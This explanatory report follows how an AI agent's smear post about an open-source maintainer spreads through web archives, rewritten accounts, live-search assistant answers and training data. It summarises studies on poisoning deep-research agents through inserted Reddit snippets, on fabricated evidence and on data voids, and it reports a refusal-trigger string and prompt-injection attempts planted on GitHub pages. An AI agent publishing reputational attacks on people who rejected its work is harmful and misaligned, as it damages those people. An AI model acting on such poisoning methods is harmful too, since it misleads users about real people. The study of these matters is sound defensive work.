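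In November 2025 The Atlantic reported that Common Crawl hadn't deleted articles that publishers had asked it to remove. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, the reporter, Alex Reisner, quoted Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, as saying of the archive, "You can't delete anything from it." Skrenta didn't explain the source of figures suggesting that removals were 50, 70 or 80% complete. Reisner also found that the search tool on Common Crawl's website returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained the newspaper's articles. He found the same kind of false result for more than 1,000 other domains.

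Skrenta (2025) replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight*, denying that he had lied to publishers but confirming the technical point. Common Crawl stores pages in WARC files, a standard format for web archives, and he wrote that it can't edit them after publication "without breaking their integrity". When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public tools. Skrenta added that those tools were built for efficient search and never meant to confirm removals, so "no captures" reflects how the index works, not what the files contain.

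The two sides disagree about whether Common Crawl misled anyone, but they agree that the old files stay as they are, which is what matters to a target. Skrenta called this standard practice for large web archives, and a comparison with the UK government's web archive partly supports him. The National Archives' *Removing content* explains that the archive can't change passages within a stored page but can remove whole pages. So an archive that uses archive files can still withdraw a page from the public. Common Crawl's position is harder because it gives its files away. Even if it rebuilt them all, companies that had already downloaded the old versions would still have them.

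Many of these users don't know about the legal notices Common Crawl has received, so it publishes a registry of material that owners have asked it to exclude. Users then have to decide whether to remove that material from their own copies.

Even publishers with lawyers have found this difficult. In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected content and remove what it already held. In its letter, the trade body alleges that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed that it was complying, then said after long delays that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. A person whom an agent has attacked is in a weaker position, because Common Crawl's opt-outs are for people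 who own the content or run the site, and the target doesn't own the content or run the site.

Nobody seems to have reported whether Common Crawl collected the Rathbun post. If it did, the same dataset may lack Shambaugh's reply, because his blog blocks AI systems and the block might also stop Common Crawl's crawler. Shambaugh wrote that after the attack he spent some time trying to turn the block off but couldn't work out how. The AI Incident Database reproduces long passages of his account, so a crawler that can't read his blog can still collect much of his side there.

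### Rewritten accounts

A rewritten account has its own text, title and address, so deleting the source post doesn't remove it. Two pages about Shambaugh's case are examples, though neither is a reliable source on what happened. Atoms' *When Algorithms Go Rogue* (2026), on a software company's website, appears to be machine-written. The Daily Perspective's *Autonomous AI Agent Publishes Reputational Attack After Code Rejection* (2026) carries the byline of "Zara Mitchell", whom the site describes as an AI persona.

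| Detail | The case itself | Atoms | The Daily Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | MJ Rathbun, run by an anonymous stranger | "Sham", the victim's own assistant | MJ Rathbun |
| Where the attack appeared | The agent's website | The victim's blog | An unnamed platform without moderation |
| The accusations | Prejudice, gatekeeping, hypocrisy, insecurity | Plagiarism, misleading data, near-fraud | Discrimination, insecurity, protecting a "fiefdom" |
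| The operator | Came forward anonymously after about six days | None, since the agent belonged to the victim | Never came forward, but later contacted Shambaugh |
| What happened to the post | Stayed up after the apology | The victim quickly took it down | Not mentioned |

The first half of the Atoms article is almost entirely fiction, including a made-up editor with "deep concerns" about the victim's ethics. The second half draws on the Hacker News discussion and refers correctly to OpenClaw, code requests and the invented quotations in Ars Technica. The article doesn't indicate that the two halves describe different events. The software may have been able to read the forum but not Shambaugh's blog, and made up a story from the blog's name, theshamblog. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would resemble what Shambaugh thinks happened at Ars Technica. The article contains numbered citations,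 but its header lists zero references.

Plagiarism and fraud are much more serious charges than anything in the agent's post, and they are the kind of factual claim that defamation law covers. The article describes these invented accusations as false throughout. It never uses Shambaugh's name, calling the victim "Shamir" in one heading, so a search for him is unlikely to turn it up. It does name his blog, so a search for that might.

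The Daily Perspective's article is mostly accurate, but it contains the kind of mistakes that come from combining sources written at different times. The article says in one paragraph that nobody knows who runs the agent, and in the next that the operator has been in touch. It also describes the agent as still active on GitHub in late March, about a month after the agent became inactive. The site has since closed, but its articles remain online as an archive, so a reader who notices the contradiction may find no editor to correct it.

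A shorter text hides more of the original context. Longterm Wiki's *Gatekeeping in Open Source* is a catalogue entry for the agent's post. The software that wrote its summary evidently couldn't open the page, and guessed from the title that the post "likely explores power dynamics" in open-source communities, with Shambaugh as the main example. The summary doesn't mention that an AI agent wrote the post or that Shambaugh disputes it. The entry makes an insult sound like a case study and gives his full name, and the wiki serves it from more than one address.

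### Reasons to keep copies

Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account because he didn't want everything deleted. The 59-hour activity chart in his earlier post came from the account's public actions. If GitHub had deleted the account on the first day, he would probably have had far less to study, and the operator could more easily have told any story.

An archive also helped him after Ars Technica withdrew its article, because anyone could still compare the quotations with his blog and see that he hadn't written them. Patokallio benefited too, because the capture at megalodon.jp showed that someone had put his name into a page. A target who later goes to court will need proof of what the attack said, and the defendant is the person most able to delete the original. Bellingcat recommends saving crucial evidence in two places, and at least two seem necessary after the events at archive.today.

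The same guide warns that a capture preserves personal details that the subject may later want removed, and tells researchers to weigh the need for a copy against the exposure. To keep the attack out of search results for their name, a target can save a private copy or rely on a capture that people can open only if they have its address. Shambaugh instead asked for the whole account to stay public. That was reasonable for him because his rebuttal had a large audience and the agent's record supported it. For the dental technician with six pages online under her name, a public account would mostly help people find the accusation.

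## Assistants that look up a person on the web

An employer who asks an AI assistant about an applicant gets a few paragraphs instead of a list of search results. The assistant has skimmed some pages and left out most of the text. The employer learns of an accusation only if the assistant includes it, and the summary may omit details that would make a person doubt it, such as an amateurish website or the fact that the author is a program.

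### From the question to the answer

Chatbots search the web when their training hasn't given them an answer, according to Infobae's *Engañan a Gemini y ChatGPT para que den información falsa* (2026), a Spanish-language report on a BBC investigation. A model has probably learned a lot about a well-known politician but nothing about a dental technician, so a question about the technician is more likely to start a search. When little has been written about someone, the answer therefore depends more on what is online at the time.

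The assistant then writes its own queries. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied "deep-research" systems, which break the user's question into several queries, run many searches and write a long report. The wording of the queries varies from one run to the next. A question about whether an applicant would fit into a team could turn into a search for her name plus "conflict" or "complaints", where even fewer other pages compete with an attack than in a search for her name alone. The user's wording matters too. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) warns that an assistant that accepts a false assumption in a question may favour weak sources that support it.

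Search results consist of titles, addresses and snippets, which are extracts of about 25 words. The assistant decides which pages to open and may open none. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), whose test questions included facts about named people, found that models with web search often answer from the snippets alone. A model that does this misses much of the information readers use to judge how far to trust a page. A snippet from the Rathbun post could easily include Shambaugh's name and the word "gatekeeping" but omit that the author was an AI agent whose code he had just rejected.

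Opening the page is of limited help because the assistant usually keeps only part of it. Zhang and colleagues examined three open systems. Co-STORM joins the text of the pages it has found and cuts the result to 1,000 words per turn of its internal discussion. STORM allows 4,000 words. OmniThink splits pages into pieces of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three that best match each section of its report. Triedman explained in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that many such systems use similarity to the query as a stand-in for accuracy. A paragraph that accuses someone by full name is very similar to a query about that person, so the assistant may keep it and drop a less similar note elsewhere on the site about who runs the site.

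Next, the model turns the surviving passages into prose. It can state a claim as fact, attribute it to a source, dispute it or leave it out. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) examined what happens when AI systems receive false AI-generated text as source material. Complete false claims appeared more often in the output, but with less open endorsement, and some were worded cautiously or attributed to a source. Attributing an accusation to "one blog post" is more honest than stating it as fact, but the employer still reads the whole accusation.

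Many assistants also list their sources, which lets a careful reader check them, but the list doesn't show what kind of source each one is. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes how chatbots including ChatGPT and Google's Gemini used material from the Pravda network, a large group of websites that spread Kremlin propaganda. The chatbots didn't mention the network's links to Russia, even though the sources they gave included reports proving those links.

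### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested how much work it takes to get a false claim about a named person into AI answers. He used himself as the subject. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he explained that he had received a tip that such manipulation was easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that he spent about 20 minutes on one post on his own website, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first and cited a championship in South Dakota that doesn't exist.

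Infobae reports that within about 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above ordinary search results) and Google's AI Mode (a conversational form of search) were presenting his claims as fact. They cited the post as a reliable source, though they had found no independent support for it. Anthropic's Claude treated the post as a possible joke and didn't repeat the claims.

OpenAI told the BBC that it works to detect and stop such manipulation, and Google's spokesperson said that its filters keep 99% of results free of spam. Google's figure covers search as a whole, so it offers little reassurance about a subject that almost nobody searches for, such as the one Germain picked. Gizmodo noted that Google's chart of interest in the topic was a flat line. His page was alone in a data void, as a page about a little-known person might be.

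Germain's test is limited evidence about smears because his claim was harmless, flattering and about himself, so assistants had little reason to avoid repeating it. An assistant might be less likely to repeat a fraud accusation against a private person, or more likely to if a sober accusation seemed more plausible than a hot-dog championship. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test with a serious accusation against a private person, probably because running one on the open web would mean smearing somebody.

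### How the false page got into the answers

The title of *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), a Schneier on Security blog post about Germain's test, mislabels the test. The assistants found Germain's page through live search, and the models' weights didn't change. AI companies don't collect a new web page, train a model on it and release that model to the public within a day. The assistants also cited Germain's page, which is consistent with their having just found it.

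Answers that depend on live search can change as quickly as the web does, which matters to a person who has been accused. By 25 February, an anonymous reader of Schneier on Security had asked xAI's Grok about the hot-dog contest. In the answer the reader pasted, Grok described Germain as the "self-proclaimed" champion, who had published a "deliberately fake article" to show how easily AI systems pick up such claims. Other people had written about the hoax by then, and Grok's answer reflected their accounts.

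This is one answer from one chatbot, and Grok was not among the systems that reports say Germain had fooled. But it suggests that publicity can correct an assistant within weeks without anyone removing anything. Shambaugh had similar publicity, but for someone whose case no journalist covers, live search would keep finding the same page.

According to Dnes.bg's *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи*, a Bulgarian report on Germain's later follow-up, the BBC found people using the same trick to dismiss health concerns about supplements and to influence what Google's AI told users about retirement. Google and other companies appeared to be strengthening their defences, but there was evidence that people were still using the technique. Lily Ray, a search consultant, told Germain that AI answers make the problem worse because they give people one version to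 accept instead of the ten links Google used to give them to compare.

### Google's new wording

On 15 May 2026 Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the definition of spam in its spam policies. The old definition, which Search Engine Land quotes beside the new one, covered techniques to deceive users or manipulate Google's systems "into ranking content highly". Google may act against sites that break the rule.

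The new wording looks like a response to Germain. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) discusses it alongside the BBC investigation. Google presents the wording as a clarification of rules it already enforced. PPC Land (2026) also found that the update adds no new rules and only states that the existing ones cover AI answers.

The policy probably doesn't cover a typical smear by an AI agent, because it concerns techniques meant to push content into prominence. MJ Rathbun wrote about creating a permanent public record, but there is no sign that it did anything to influence AI answers beyond publishing and linking to a post with Shambaugh's name in the title. A person who writes one sincere but unfair blog post about a neighbour does much the same. A rule broad enough to cover both would also cover a large part of the web, and it would still apply only to Google's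 search results, not to ChatGPT or Claude.

### Thirteen words on Reddit

Germain tested only one silly claim, so his result could have been luck. Controlled experiments give a better idea of how often a single false text gets into an assistant's answer. Zhang and colleagues, at Cornell Tech, asked their three open systems 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, dating apps and cancelling a broadband contract. Before each system read its search results, their software added a short recommendation for a made-up product or business to the text of a real page, often a Reddit thread, without publishing anything false. The system then read the altered text as if an ordinary user had posted it.

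In the main test, the researchers added about 13 words to the snippet of one page. That page came up in 57 to 76% of runs, depending on the system. When it came up, the finished report named the fictional product or business in 38 to 51% of cases. Reports never included the invented name when the altered page didn't come up. Across all runs, 22 to 37% of reports included it.

For a person's name, the rates among runs where the page came up are probably more relevant. Many pages could answer a question about dating apps, so whether a particular thread appears is partly chance. There are only seven pages about the dental technician, including the attack. Co-STORM collected an average of 12.5 pages per question and STORM 28.4, so either could include all seven. OmniThink averaged 5.9 and might miss the attack.

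The 38 to 51% figure is much less certain for accusations, because the researchers tested recommendations. Even among recommendations, results varied a lot by subject. A fictional alternative to a roadside-assistance company made it into 45 to 100% of the reports when its page came up, while a fictional cryptocurrency made it into 0 to 30%. The researchers suspect that the models were more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency. The models might be similarly sceptical of an accusation against a stranger. The systems also ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and a stronger model may judge sources better.

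After a draft of the study became public, moderators of Reddit forums on supplements reported that people were already attempting such attacks. Zhang and colleagues then simulated one with 460 questions adapted from those forums. In 10% of cases, Co-STORM's reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist. The rate wasn't higher mostly because the altered text came up for only about a fifth of the questions.

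The researchers considered it unethical to publish false text on the live web, so they didn't run the attack on commercial products. Instead, they counted what those products cited. In reports by Google's Gemini Deep Research, 12.1% of citations were to sites where users write the content. For OpenAI's Deep Research, the figure was 0.4% (three of 748). Because the products differ this much, an accusation may appear in one assistant's answers but not in another's.

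Zhang and colleagues also tested defences. Blocking eight big user-written sites removed the attack's route and lowered the measured quality of reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though the researchers think their measure misses much of what community advice adds. Such a blocklist wouldn't include an AI agent's personal website. Filters for unnatural text did poorly because the inserted sentences, written by a language model, were more fluent than the human comments around them.

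### When sources disagree

Other experiments used more elaborate false evidence. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested six combinations of research software and language model. None reached the researchers' chosen false conclusions without misleading documents, but with one such document they did so 54.7% of the time on average. Adding more documents raised the rate only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. At least some of these tests used documents that looked like authoritative papers, unlike an angry blog post. Still, the finding suggests that an isolated page can do harm, because an assistant may not wait for a second source.

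Larger models are vulnerable too. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested how models judge false claims with and without fabricated evidence. On the hardest set, OpenAI's GPT-5 recognised 95% of the claims as misinformation when it saw no fabricated evidence. One round of such evidence cut this to 39%, and five rounds cut it to 25%. On the easiest set, the rate fell from nearly 100% to 63%. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models may do better. MJ Rathbun's post also included what looked like evidence, such as benchmark figures and details from Shambaugh's contribution history.

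A person would weigh such a page against others, partly by asking who wrote them. Zhang told 404 Media that language models hardly do this, and treat a random Reddit comment almost the same as an article on a government website. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that sources did affect which information models chose. The researchers gave 13 openly available models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event, labelled each table with a made-up source, and made the models pick an answer. Most favoured government agencies, then newspapers, and then private individuals and social media users. All of them preferred a table with any source to one without.

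The two findings can be reconciled. Models can apparently take account of a source when it is clearly labeled, and Schuster and colleagues put the source's name directly above the information. Retrieval often makes the source less clear. A research system that joins text from a dozen pages and cuts it to fit may give the model little indication of which page each passage came from.

Even with clear labels, repetition overturned the models' preference for the government's table. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. The models reacted far more to repeated text than to how many users supported it. Two tables from two users moved the models' probabilities by an average of 34 percentage points, and the same user's table shown twice moved them by 30. When the researchers put both users' names above a single table, the shift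 was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's table.

This makes copies of an accusation more dangerous than their credibility would suggest. If one search returns the source post, an archived capture and a content site's retelling, an assistant may in effect count one accusation three times. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* found that extra documents added little to the success rate, but one document had already succeeded in more than half of its tests. Repetition probably matters most where a better source contradicts the claim, as Shambaugh's rebuttal does.

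Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect by up to 79.2% by training one small model further and instructing it to consider credibility. An instruction alone usually wasn't enough. Their tests were artificial, with neat tables, equally plausible facts and no step-by-step reasoning by the models. A commercial assistant that compares full articles might do better, and its developers can also filter out duplicates before the model reads them.

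### A possible advantage for machine-written text

An agent's post attacking someone might also rank above that person's own reply because a machine wrote it. Many retrieval systems use a neural retriever, a model that turns queries and passages into numbers and picks the closest matches. These retrievers can rank a machine-written passage above a human-written one with the same meaning, a tendency that researchers call source bias.

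This bias may come from how developers train these retrievers. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) argues that the examples used to teach relevance also teach retrievers to rely on superficial features of the text, which favours machine writing. If so, the bias would vary between retrievers. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) examines when it appears and how further training affects it. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that older systems that match keywords show no consistent preference for human or machine writing.

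This is a minor worry for most targets, because a retriever's preference determines which of many similar passages an assistant reads, and a search for a rare name returns few of them. It could matter in a case like Shambaugh's, where many texts cover the same events and an assistant has room for only a few extracts.

### Two audits of the Pravda network

Two groups tested how often chatbots repeat false claims published by the Pravda network, and their results differed widely. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. In October 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put the figure at 5% in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy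 School's Misinformation Review.

| Audit | What the researchers asked | What counted as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, published March 2025 | Questions about 15 false claims, put to ten chatbots | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| NewsGuard, May 2025 | Questions about Pravda claims, put to ten chatbots | Repeating the claim or failing to respond | 24% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, run in April 2025 | 13 questions, each put to four chatbots eight times | Supporting the claim | 5% |

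The May figure, from NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), is lower than March's even though it counts non-answers as failures. The chatbots may therefore have improved, or the questions may have been easier.

Much of the gap between NewsGuard's results and the Harvard study's probably comes from how they worded their questions. According to The Daily Declaration (2025), one of NewsGuard's questions was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Ukraine's president had not banned it, but the question presupposes that he had. The Harvard researchers asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), records no links to Pravda in the answers to this version. A "why" question invites the assistant to look for an explanation, and the pages most likely to offer one are those that spread the claim.

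Scoring may explain some of the rest. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats a false claim and only urges caution. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for blurring the line between repeating a claim and flagging it, for not publishing its full list of questions, and for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. Timing may also have contributed. NewsGuard's report was already online by late April, when the Harvard researchers collected their answers, and it gave chatbots a source that called the claims false. In an informal retest reported that November, the University of Technology Sydney (2025) found that ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers.

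NewsGuard uses innocent questions, leading questions and questions that imitate a malicious user, and its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* responds to critics of the last two. This approach has some merit, though, because real people do ask leading questions. A recruiter who half remembers a headline may not ask for a balanced profile of Scott Shambaugh. The recruiter is at least as likely to ask "Why did he discriminate against that contributor?", which assumes that the accusation is true.

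### Why 5% is little comfort for a private person

Alyukov and colleagues studied why chatbots cite Pravda. One theory is "grooming", in which Russia floods the web with articles so that AI systems absorb them, but the researchers thought data voids were a better explanation. Of their 13 questions, three were about widely debunked claims, five were NewsGuard's, and five were about details so obscure that only Pravda had covered them. Chatbots cited Pravda in 34 of 416 answers, including 20 to the obscure questions, 14 to NewsGuard's, and none to those about widely debunked claims.

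Data voids and deliberate seeding can both explain how false stories reach chatbots, and Lawfare describes stories that arrived by each route. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose. An AI agent that attacks an obscure person fills a void without any such strategy, just by being the first to write at length about that person.

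The low figure of 5% therefore applies mainly to subjects that journalists and fact-checkers cover. A search for a dental technician's name is much more like the obscure questions, where the only detailed source was the unreliable one. Newspapers haven't covered her, so none has debunked the claim that she mistreats her colleagues.

Even on obscure subjects, the chatbots were usually careful. Only four of the 34 answers used Pravda to support a false claim. But only one of the other 30 plainly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About a third included the network in a set of "conflicting reports". This is sloppy for a geopolitical claim and could be quite damaging for a claim about a person, since an employer whose assistant reports conflicting accounts of an applicant's honesty has a reason to choose someone else.

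The results also differed by product. Google's Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, well above the other three, and its answers varied most when it was asked the same question again. Copilot produced nearly all the links to Pravda. A target who checks one assistant once and sees nothing wrong therefore can't assume that an employer will see the same.

### The chatbots that stopped talking

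Shambaugh thought safety filters had often cut short his chatbot trials because the subject was so sensitive. He called such self-regulation important but said it wouldn't help with openly available models that people run on their own computers.

Two readers offered a more mundane explanation in the comments. Anthropic has a special string of text that makes Claude refuse to continue, and people had posted it all over the agent's GitHub pages. Claude would stop if it came across the string while looking for facts on those pages. One of the readers also reported many attempts at prompt injection, which is text written so that an AI system will treat it as an instruction.

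The readers' explanation of Claude's refusals is more convincing than Shambaugh's because it identifies a specific trigger on the pages Claude would visit. It doesn't apply to other companies' chatbots, and nobody appears to have tested it by asking the same questions with those pages blocked. If it is right, the refusals had nothing to do with how Claude would have judged the accusation, and an assistant that had read only news coverage could have answered.

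Shambaugh's trials suggest that strangers can change what an assistant is able to report about someone by writing on a page it is likely to visit. The people who posted the string presumably wanted to stop the agent, but they may also have stopped some assistants from explaining that the agent was in the wrong. The trials don't settle whether an assistant would call Shambaugh a prejudiced hypocrite, as he feared.

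### When the rebuttal is behind a block

Because Shambaugh's blog blocks AI crawlers, an assistant might read the attack in full and be unable to open the reply.

Reddit provides the best evidence on how assistants treat pages that block direct downloads. The three systems that Zhang and colleagues tested could see only search snippets of Reddit threads, about 25 words long. They still used those snippets, and Co-STORM cited the altered one every time it came up. An assistant may similarly see a snippet of a blocked rebuttal, as long as a search engine still lists it.

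The researchers also gave the systems whole Reddit threads from an archive, with a longer false passage of about 130 words at the end. The passage made up at most 3.9% of the text the systems retrieved. When the systems retrieved an altered thread, their reports still named the invented product or business 30 to 53% of the time. Two of the three systems did so somewhat less often than with snippets, so surrounding text may slightly reduce the effect of a false claim. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers altered three pages per topic in this test and only one in the snippet test.

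If a site blocks assistants from reading a rebuttal and they see only its title and a snippet, the title matters a lot. From Shambaugh's title, "An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me", an assistant can learn who wrote the attack and what he thinks of it. A reply called "Some thoughts on last week" would be useless without the full text. But a snippet is too short to explain that the project had set the task aside for new programmers, or that its developers later found the speedup not worth having. A model that can't open a page may also make up its contents, as Shambaugh thinks ChatGPT did for Ars Technica.

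An owner who wanted to keep AI companies from training on the site loses that protection by removing the block, and removing it isn't always easy, as Shambaugh found when he tried. Other pages can supply what the blocked site doesn't, as news reports and the AI Incident Database do in his case. If someone's only defence is a post on a blocked site, an assistant may find the whole attack but only a sentence or two of the reply.

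## What a model learns from a few pages about a person

An assistant that finds nothing about a person on the web may still answer from what its model learned in training. But models train on far more text than they can later recall, and they are most likely to lose facts that appear on only a few pages.

### From a crawled page to a model's weights

A model can learn from a page only if someone has collected it. Many training sets begin with Common Crawl, whose old files still contain whatever it collected, but some are narrower. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) describes two well-known training sets. OpenWebText contains the text of pages linked from Reddit, so it would miss a post that nobody linked to there. C4 is 305 gigabytes of English text filtered from Common Crawl.

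Developers next filter out spam, garbled text and other pages that teach a model little, using rules that vary between developers. A filter based on writing quality would probably keep the Rathbun post, which is fluent and cites benchmark figures. Such a filter can't check whether Shambaugh really felt threatened by a piece of code.

Developers then remove duplicates because models perform better without them (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*). An archived capture and a copied repository contain the same text as the source post, so only one of the three may remain. A rewritten account is more likely to stay because its wording is different.

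The training software then runs the remaining text through the model in batches and adjusts the weights after each one. Developers may train on some of the data more than once. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) distinguishes passes through the data from "exposures", the number of times a particular fact appears during training. In its example, a single pass through Common Crawl might expose a model to the capital of the United States a million times. If only three pages mention an accusation, one pass gives the model about three exposures, or fewer if some of those pages are missing from the training data.

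Some models also finish training with a short stage on a separate mix of text. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) notes that the open OLMo-2 models do this, which makes it harder to count how many times they saw a sentence. The study uses Infini-gram, a free tool that finds every exact copy of a sentence in certain open training sets in about thirty milliseconds. Its count is a minimum, because it misses copies with a curly quotation mark or a different line break and doesn't cover OLMo-2's final mix. In principle, a target could look up a sentence from an attack this way. But the two training sets in the study are older than the attack on Shambaugh, and a target can't search a commercial model's training data if the company keeps it private.

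### Why a model forgets most of what it reads

Chang and colleagues studied how a model learns and forgets facts by taking partly trained versions of OLMo, an earlier open model, and continuing the training with added passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times word for word, some ten times in different words, and some only once. The researchers then tracked how likely the model was to complete sentences about those subjects correctly.

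The probability jumped each time the model trained on a passage, then fell as training moved on to other text. The loss is fastest at first, with roughly as much of the gain lost between the tenth and the hundredth step as between the hundredth and the thousandth. The gains therefore add up only if the model sees the fact again before the last gain has disappeared. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows this the "learnability threshold". They suggest that a model never learns a fact whose appearances are further apart than this, however long the training lasts.

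The researchers estimated the threshold from facts they added themselves, and they expect it to vary between kinds of facts. Still, it explains why a model can learn almost nothing from a page in its training data, since three pages scattered among billions will usually be very far apart.

Varied wording also helps a model retain a fact. Identical passages produced a larger initial gain than paraphrases, but the gain faded faster, and the two were about level by the end of the experiment. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found something similar in a model with four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. Repeating one statement could teach the model to recite a fact but not to use it. Eight times as much training on the same statement did not help with questions that required applying the fact or combining it with others. Training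 on 24 different prompts and restatements reduced the shortfall to 5.4 percentage points. So a handful of retellings should teach a model more than the same number of exact copies, even if no one removes the duplicates.

### How many exposures a fact needs

Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had mostly answered those wrong too.

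These figures don't mean that ten pages give an accusation a 25% chance of being learned. A model can guess some trivia answers from related knowledge, but it has no such knowledge for guessing a stranger's alleged misconduct. The document counts also overstate exposure, because only a third of the documents in a sample the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question.

Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this by inventing biographies and controlling how often each fact appeared in training. Models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, and about one bit when each appeared 100 times. When the training data contained seven parts of junk to one part of useful text, capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts that appeared 100 times and by a factor of three for facts that appeared 300 times.

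*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), the newest study to plot accuracy against number of exposures, added invented facts to the training text of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than producing a claim unprompted.

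| Study | What the models had to learn | How recall changed with exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | Answers to trivia questions | About 25% correct with 10 documents, over 55% with 10,000 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 1 bit per parameter at 100 exposures, 2 bits at 1,000 |
| *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* | Invented facts, tested by multiple choice | Steep rise up to about 300 exposures, level near 1,000 |

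*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes a threshold frequency for learning facts that depends on the model's size, so no single number will hold for every model. Larger models do better with rare facts, but size has not solved the problem. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model might need about a quadrillion parameters to answer rare questions well from its weights alone. Four years later, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found persistent failures on knowledge that seldom appears in training data.

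The same pattern holds for facts about people. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested 15 models on facts about 200 individuals by checking whether each model rated the true answer above false alternatives. Models had memorised more about people with a larger web presence, and larger models had memorised more overall. The dental technician with six pages about her is therefore among the people a model is least likely to have memorised anything about, including what an agent wrote about her.

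### Three copies and three thousand accounts

A rough calculation shows how far a typical smear falls short of these thresholds:

expected exposures = copies × share collected × share kept after filtering × passes

Three copies is realistic for a private person, since it is close to the average per person that Krolik and Hill found on the slander sites. Three thousand rewritten accounts would require wide news coverage or a deliberate campaign. The other inputs below are assumptions, chosen to cover a wide range because developers rarely publish the real ones.

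| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share collected (assumed) | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Share kept after filtering (assumed) | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Passes (assumed) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Expected exposures from 3 copies | 0.06 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Expected exposures from 3,000 accounts | 60 | 900 | 4,800 |

Allen-Zhu and Li's models still learned poorly at 100 exposures, and even on the most generous assumptions, three copies give fewer than five. In the middle case, each copy has a 15% chance of reaching the training data. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets in is about 39%. If the copies are identical, removing duplicates lowers these figures further.

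With 3,000 accounts, the answer depends on the assumptions. The low case, at 60 exposures, is below the published thresholds. The middle case is near the point where the curves flatten, and the high case is well past it.

Commercial models are much larger than most of those in the exposure experiments, so they may learn more from each exposure. But they also train on much more text, so they have longer to forget between exposures.

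The content of the 3,000 accounts also matters. An accusation usually gets thousands of retellings because journalists and others write about it. In Shambaugh's case, most of them would report that an AI agent attacked an engineer, and a model trained on them would probably learn that. A campaign would be more dangerous, because an agent can easily write the same accusation in thousands of different ways without mentioning where it came from. Software that removes exact duplicates would leave those pages in.

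### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) seems to suggest that a few hundred malicious documents are enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch to see how many documents it takes.

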